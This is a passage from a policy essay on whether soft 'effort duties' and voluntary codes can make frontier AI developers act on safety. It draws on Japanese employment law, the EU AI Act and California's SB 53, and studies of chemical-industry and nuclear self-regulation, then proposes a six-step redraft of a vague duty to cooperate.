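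*EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026) reports that in October the Commission was still drafting its procedures for fines. The absence of fines after four months is therefore weak evidence that developers are complying, or that the AI Office is reluctant to act.

### How the EU softened its AI literacy duty

One duty in the same Act became weaker. Article 4 originally required companies that supply or use AI systems to take measures to ensure, "to their best extent, a sufficient level of AI literacy" among their staff, as quoted in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 4 AI literacy*. This was one of the closest European equivalents to a best-efforts duty, since companies had to try to reach an undefined standard.

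In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to abolish companies' AI literacy duty and have governments encourage AI literacy instead. The Council, which represents the member states, also preferred a voluntary approach. The European Parliament insisted on keeping a weaker version of the duty, and the final text follows its wording almost exactly, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026).

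Since late July 2026, companies have had to take measures "to support the development of AI literacy", but the new article does not require them to guarantee any particular level for any individual. In the preamble to the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), legislators explain that strict obligations did not suit every company and burdened smaller ones in particular. They also call AI literacy a strategic priority "regardless of regulatory obligations and potential sanctions". That is a reasonable hope, but it could equally have been used to argue against creating the duty at all.

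Under the old wording, an official could ask whether a company's training was good enough. A company that runs one short course now has a much better defense. But the new duty is easier to apply to a company that does nothing, which is where the Tokyo High Court set the threshold for a breach in the Showa Shell case. Germany's regulator still advises companies to keep records, because a lack of AI literacy could count as a breach of the company's duty of care if someone is harmed (Bundesnetzagentur's *AI literacy*).

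The older employment duties mostly became stricter or stayed as they were. Legislators weakened the EU's literacy duty in response to complaints about its cost. It had applied for less than eighteen months, which was too short to learn much about its effect.

### Recorded practice or changed conduct

Much of what these laws require was already common among the leading developers. All twelve companies with published safety frameworks had issued them before SB 53 took effect, and most had done so before the EU's duties began. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus among regulators on publishing and implementing such frameworks, which is easier to reach when large companies already have them. OpenAI said its new framework explains how its existing practices fit the regulations. It had also published safety reports on its main models for years, so the 2026 reports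 are not evidence that the law worked.

The argument that the laws changed laggards' behavior rests mainly on what companies can no longer do. Under SB 53, a large developer can weaken its framework but cannot withdraw it or decline to write one. The EU also sent requests to more than twice as many companies as had published frameworks by the end of 2025, and it can fine a developer for ignoring a request even if the developer never made a voluntary promise.

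So far there are few examples of lagging developers that improved. Mistral and Zhipu had not published a framework by mid-2026, but they may not have been breaking the law. California exempts developers below its revenue threshold from the duty to publish one, and the EU code mainly requires companies to give their frameworks to the AI Office. EU enforcement had also not begun by then. Any improvement since August may be visible only to officials.

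The best-documented change is at OpenAI, the company that scored highest on the White House commitments. It added two risks that its own policy had left out, then apparently released three models without publishing the ratings it had promised.

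## Whether the employment evidence applies to AI developers

The employment evidence applies to AI developers only where the conditions behind it also hold for them. Employers seem to have been most likely to change when officials wanted a specific act, outsiders could see whether the employer had done it, and somebody followed up. It also helped if bad publicity would hurt them, a binding rule looked likely, and complying cost them little more than it cost their competitors. Nobody has tested these conditions separately, so applying them to another industry takes judgment.

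| Condition | Japanese employers | Frontier developers |
|---|---|---|
| Specific act | Yes for retirement ages and hiring quotas, no for equal treatment | Possible for reports and documents, hard for safety itself |
| Outcome outsiders can see | Often, from work rules and headcounts | Mostly limited to what the company publishes |
| Official who follows up | Local labour offices | Few specialists, but also few companies |
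| Harm from bad publicity | Greatest for well-known firms | Great worldwide, less certain in any one country |
| Credible threat of a binding rule | Often distant for years | Close in Japan, already law in the EU and California |
| Low cost relative to rivals | Often, because firms could spread or offset the cost | Yes for paperwork, no for delay |

### Specific acts and secret training

Labour officials could compare a retirement age with 60 or a hiring rate with a quota, but AI safety has no equivalent number. The closest is the computing power used to train a model, which roughly indicates how capable the model is but not how safe it is. Legislators can still require specific acts, such as reporting an incident within 72 hours, so they do not have to write clauses as vague as Japan's duty to cooperate. However, a developer can perform the required act and still have an unsafe model.

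A bigger difference is that outsiders may notice nothing about how a company trains a model until something goes wrong, whereas a worker who had to leave at 55 knew it, and so did the union. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, 2025) found that developers were most secretive about their training data, the computing power they used for training, and how people used their main models after release. The average transparency score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Some of that fall may be due to changes in the index, which used new indicators and covered companies such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time.

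Japan's voluntary code on training data will be a hard test because it concerns one of the subjects companies least like to discuss. The code also covers overseas operators that provide AI in Japan, according to The Japan Times' *Government urges AI firms to disclose learning data* (2026).

### Few companies, mostly foreign

Japan's labour offices collect reports from more than 200,000 employers. The country's AI officials would have perhaps ten or twenty frontier developers to follow up, few enough for one official to know every company's record. The government apparently drew up its planned bill with two of these developers in mind, OpenAI and Anthropic (*Japan to Revise AI Law to Introduce Penalties*). However, compliance would be harder to check, because judging whether a developer has tested a model properly takes specialists with access to the model, while anyone can read a set of work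 rules in an afternoon.

The small number of AI developers also changes what counts as success. Most workers benefit if nine employers in ten comply, but the same compliance rate among developers may still leave one who releases a model that causes damage.

Most of these companies have their headquarters abroad. A Japanese employer dealt with the labour ministry for decades and could expect officials to remember an unhelpful answer. Developers in San Francisco have fewer such ties, although some sell to the Japanese government. Officials also cannot send reminders to developers they cannot identify, and members of the Cabinet Office working group raised the problem of freely downloadable open-weight models whose developers are unknown (日本時事新聞).

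### Who minds bad publicity

Frontier developers are famous, so publicity should be more effective. The best evidence comes from 33/50, a voluntary program that the US Environmental Protection Agency launched in 1991. Companies promised to cut their emissions of 17 harmful chemicals by 33% by 1992 and by 50% by 1995, and faced no penalty if they failed.

Ruohao Zhang and Neha Khanna studied 8,670 plants in 11 industries, as described in Penn State's *Public pressure influences whether companies reduce their environmental impact*. On average, plants that joined the program polluted about as much as plants that didn't. Major polluters that joined cut their emissions compared with those that stayed out, but smaller polluters that joined did not, and some polluted more. Zhang and Khanna's explanation is that journalists and campaigners watched the big polluters, while the small ones could benefit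 from the program's reputation without doing anything. The big polluters also had more pollution to cut, and perhaps cheaper ways to cut it, so public attention may not be the whole reason.

If attention matters, publishing names should work better on OpenAI or Google than on a little-known lab with an equally capable model. It should also work less well when only one country publishes them, because a frontier developer can earn most of its revenue elsewhere, whereas an employer that Japan's labour ministry named still had to recruit in Japan.

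### A close threat and very little time

*The Effects of Mandatory and Voluntary Regulatory Pressures on Firms' Environmental Strategies* (Aragón-Correa, Marcus and Vogel, 2020), a review of research in leading management journals, reports that managers adopt more ambitious environmental strategies when they expect stronger regulation. This supports Araki's view that employers prepare for binding rules they expect. Frontier developers are under more pressure from the prospect of binding rules than most employers were.

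AI developers have had much less time than employers had, though. Araki's account depends on slow changes in what employers consider normal. The median conversion took 14 years, and Japanese retirement ages began to rise faster only about four years after the effort duty. ChatGPT became public only about four years before December 2026, and the technology has since moved so fast that Japan had to redraft its AI Basic Plan within months (Japan Herald's *Japan to enhance global cooperation on AI risks*).

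Developers can also react faster than employers could. A company with a seniority pay scale needs years to change it, whereas OpenAI paused some of its training in August 2026 and again in September. But an effort duty on developers would have to work through deadlines and exposure, because a gradual change in attitudes would probably come several model generations too late.

### The cost of being slower than a rival

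A later retirement age raised employers' costs gradually, and companies offset part of the increase by holding down older workers' pay. For a frontier developer, the main burden of safety testing is delay. Suppose a thorough safety test costs $2 million and delays a launch by a month. The money is trivial for a company with billions in revenue, but if its nearest rival is three months behind, the delay uses up a third of its lead.

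Developers therefore have little reason to refuse a duty to write something down, but a strong reason to resist a duty to wait. Anthropic's six-week delay in late 2026 suggests that a developer may sometimes accept waiting, but no statute required that delay. Waiting is less of a disadvantage when the duty applies to all the leading developers at once, but a single country can impose such a duty only on companies that want to do business there.

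### Self-regulation in chemicals and nuclear power

Unlike self-regulation, effort duties are statutory, but both rely on companies to act without a fine. Researchers have much better data on self-regulation. The best-studied case is Responsible Care, which the US chemical industry's trade association created in 1989, after an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people. The share of the public with a favorable opinion of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990.

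Every member of the association had to join the program. Its codes contained more than 100 management practices, but each company chose its own targets and assessed its own progress, much as frontier developers do with their safety frameworks. When King and Lenox studied the program in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, the association had never expelled a member for falling short.

King and Lenox followed 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. They compared each plant's toxic pollution with the amount expected for its size and line of business. Members of Responsible Care improved no faster than non-members, and in some models they improved more slowly. Yet the industry as a whole cut its toxic emissions, weighted by how harmful each chemical was, by nearly half. Anyone who looked only at the members' progress could have mistaken that trend for an effect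 of the program.

Members polluted more than similar companies to begin with, which weakened the comparison. They may have joined because they found pollution especially hard to reduce. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger tried to correct for this in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* by using facts about a company's other plants. For example, political pressure on a Dow Chemical plant in New Jersey might persuade Dow to join. Its Louisiana plant would then be in the program too, although nothing in Louisiana had changed.

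A study of 2,735 plants from 1988 to 2001 found no reduction in pollution attributable to membership. In several versions of the analysis, members' plants had 7–9% more toxic air pollution relative to their size than equivalent plants, which would cancel about a year of the industry's normal progress. The method assumes that what a company learns at one plant does not make it cheaper to clean up another. That assumption may be wrong, but the other study has different weaknesses and also found no benefit.

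Oversight appears to make companies more likely to keep promises to police themselves. Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, studied US industrial plants regulated under the Clean Air Act, some of which had made such a promise. Plants were more likely to keep it if regulators closely watched them and their competitors. They were also more likely to keep it if they had made it without an explicit threat of sanctions, and less likely if they had a poor compliance record. Inspection and threats may therefore have different effects, since a company that promises under threat may only want the threat to go away. But companies that volunteer without a threat may already be more conscientious, so removing threats would not necessarily make the others more reliable.

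Nuclear power is the encouraging case. King and Lenox cite research by Joseph Rees, who credited the industry's self-regulatory body with greatly reducing the risk of accidents. The body twice gave the government regulator its assessment of a member, and in one case the regulator ordered a shutdown. Like frontier AI, the industry had few companies, but regulation also limited competition between them, whereas frontier developers compete without that limit.

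*When Are Voluntary Environmental Programs More Effective?* (Flankova, Tashman and colleagues, 2024), the broadest recent review, combines 103 studies of 23 programs and finds that members' environmental performance depends on how rigorous the program's rules are. Rigorous programs may also attract more committed companies, which would make the rules look more effective than they are. Aragón-Correa and colleagues were more pessimistic. They thought voluntary pressure alone was unlikely to bring significant improvement, whereas binding rules usually had a strong effect.

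These findings make a bare effort duty look weak, especially if no official acts on it. They apply less directly to a duty backed by a ministry, which is closer to the nuclear case. Danger is also harder to measure in AI. King and Lenox could do their study because US law required plants to report toxic emissions every year, and they noted that such a study would be almost impossible in many other industries. No law requires AI developers to report a comparable figure for danger, and nobody yet knows how to calculate one.

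### Redrafting a duty to cooperate

Suppose a statute contains only this sentence: "Companies that provide AI must cooperate with government safety measures." Legislators could make it considerably stronger in six steps without adding a penalty.

1. **Name the act.** "A frontier developer must give the AI Safety Institute a written account of its tests for dangerous cyber and biological capabilities, with the results." This is the best-supported change. Officials made progress with retirement ages and hiring quotas, which they could specify, while employers met the vague duty of equal treatment largely on paper. A named act also makes it easier to identify a company that has done nothing, which is what mattered to the judges in the Showa Shell case.

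2. **Set a date.** "It must do so before its staff begin to use the model for their work." A date tied to public release would come too late for accidents inside the company. The evidence for deadlines is fairly good but circumstantial: safety frameworks appeared in a cluster around the Seoul deadline, and Japanese retirement ages rose faster once the government had set a target year. Neither case had a comparison group.

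3. **Require a yearly public answer.** "Each March it must publish, for every new model, whether it gave this account and, if not, why." Here the support is mixed. Aragón-Correa and colleagues cite a study in which compulsory disclosure improved companies' environmental performance only when they had the means to improve and were under other pressure too. They also cite their own finding that multinationals that communicated more about their environmental programs made less real progress. The answer should therefore be short and factual, with no room for a brochure.

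4. **Name the official.** "The institute's director must review each account, put questions to the developer within 30 days, and report to parliament every year." Short and Toffel's results support close oversight, but their inspectors worked for agencies that could also punish. Evidence for officials without that power is weaker, since Japan's 6% hiring quota for older workers failed despite orders and recommendations. Naming the director at least lets parliament see whether anyone followed up.

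5. **Allow publication of names.** "If a developer has not answered 30 days after a written warning, the minister may publish its name." The 33/50 results give this moderate support for famous companies, and the disability quota adds a little more. Publishing only the total number of refusals would be a mistake, because people would blame the whole industry and the company responsible could hide in the crowd. King and Lenox describe Responsible Care as creating that kind of "smoke screen".

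6. **Fix a review with a trigger.** "The government must review this duty after 18 months. If any frontier developer has twice failed to answer, it must submit a bill with penalties." Japan's duty to accommodate disabled customers had a scheduled review and became binding relatively fast, but that is one case. Research on looming regulation is broader, though most of it concerns environmental rules.

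A trigger based on a percentage would suit employers better than developers. If the duty covered ten developers and the threshold were 80%, two could refuse indefinitely without consequence. A trigger based on the number of refusals would avoid this, but it could let one stubborn company bring penalties on the other nine. That may be useful, since the nine would have a reason to press the tenth to comply. However, a government can only promise to submit a bill, which parliament can still reject.

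Even together, the six steps would not make a developer delay a dangerous model. They would get information to an official earlier and make it more awkward for a developer to stay silent. Japan's planned bill goes further for the most capable models, with penalties. A redraft like this one would be more useful for companies below the bill's threshold, or in countries not ready to impose fines.

### Would companies share less under pressure?

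Companies may tell officials less if an honest answer can lead to bad headlines or a stricter law. This concern is reasonable, since SB 53 already gives developers a reason to make vaguer promises, and Anthropic's old policy gave the company a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a danger threshold. Short and Toffel's finding about explicit threats also supports this concern.

But some companies also withheld information when Japan applied almost no pressure. And the EU code's signatories score above average in Wan's index, although they may have been more open before they signed. Pressure need not reduce disclosure if the rule penalizes withholding information more than reporting bad results. Under the redraft, a developer that reports an alarming test result faces no penalty for it, while one that refuses to answer risks publicity and a harsher law.

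Keeping the accounts confidential would also help. The public needs to know whether a developer answered, but a full account of how a model failed a biological weapons test could help someone misuse the model. California's confidential summaries are a precedent. But if the accounts are confidential, outsiders must trust the institute to read them carefully, so its director should report to parliament.

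### Could early rules fix the wrong practice?

The objection about premature rules is stronger. Aragón-Correa and colleagues found that rules based on outcomes generally led to more environmental progress than rules that prescribed a method, because companies could look for better solutions and had reason to exceed the minimum. AI safety has few reliably measurable outcomes, so legislators are tempted to prescribe a method. A test that makes sense in 2026 could be useless by 2028, and developers might keep running it because the law mentions it.

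Effort duties also carry this danger. Japan's 1986 guidelines on equal employment were soft, but large companies built lasting career tracks around the guidelines' narrow definition of equality.

The redraft specifies the dangers a developer must test for but lets the developer choose the tests. That reduces the risk of writing a bad method into law, but it also lets a developer choose an easy test, as SB 53 largely does. The institute could publish examples of adequate tests and replace them every few months, which would be easier than amending a statute. Developers that used other tests would still have to explain why, and a specialist who had seen every company's answers would be well placed to judge the explanation.
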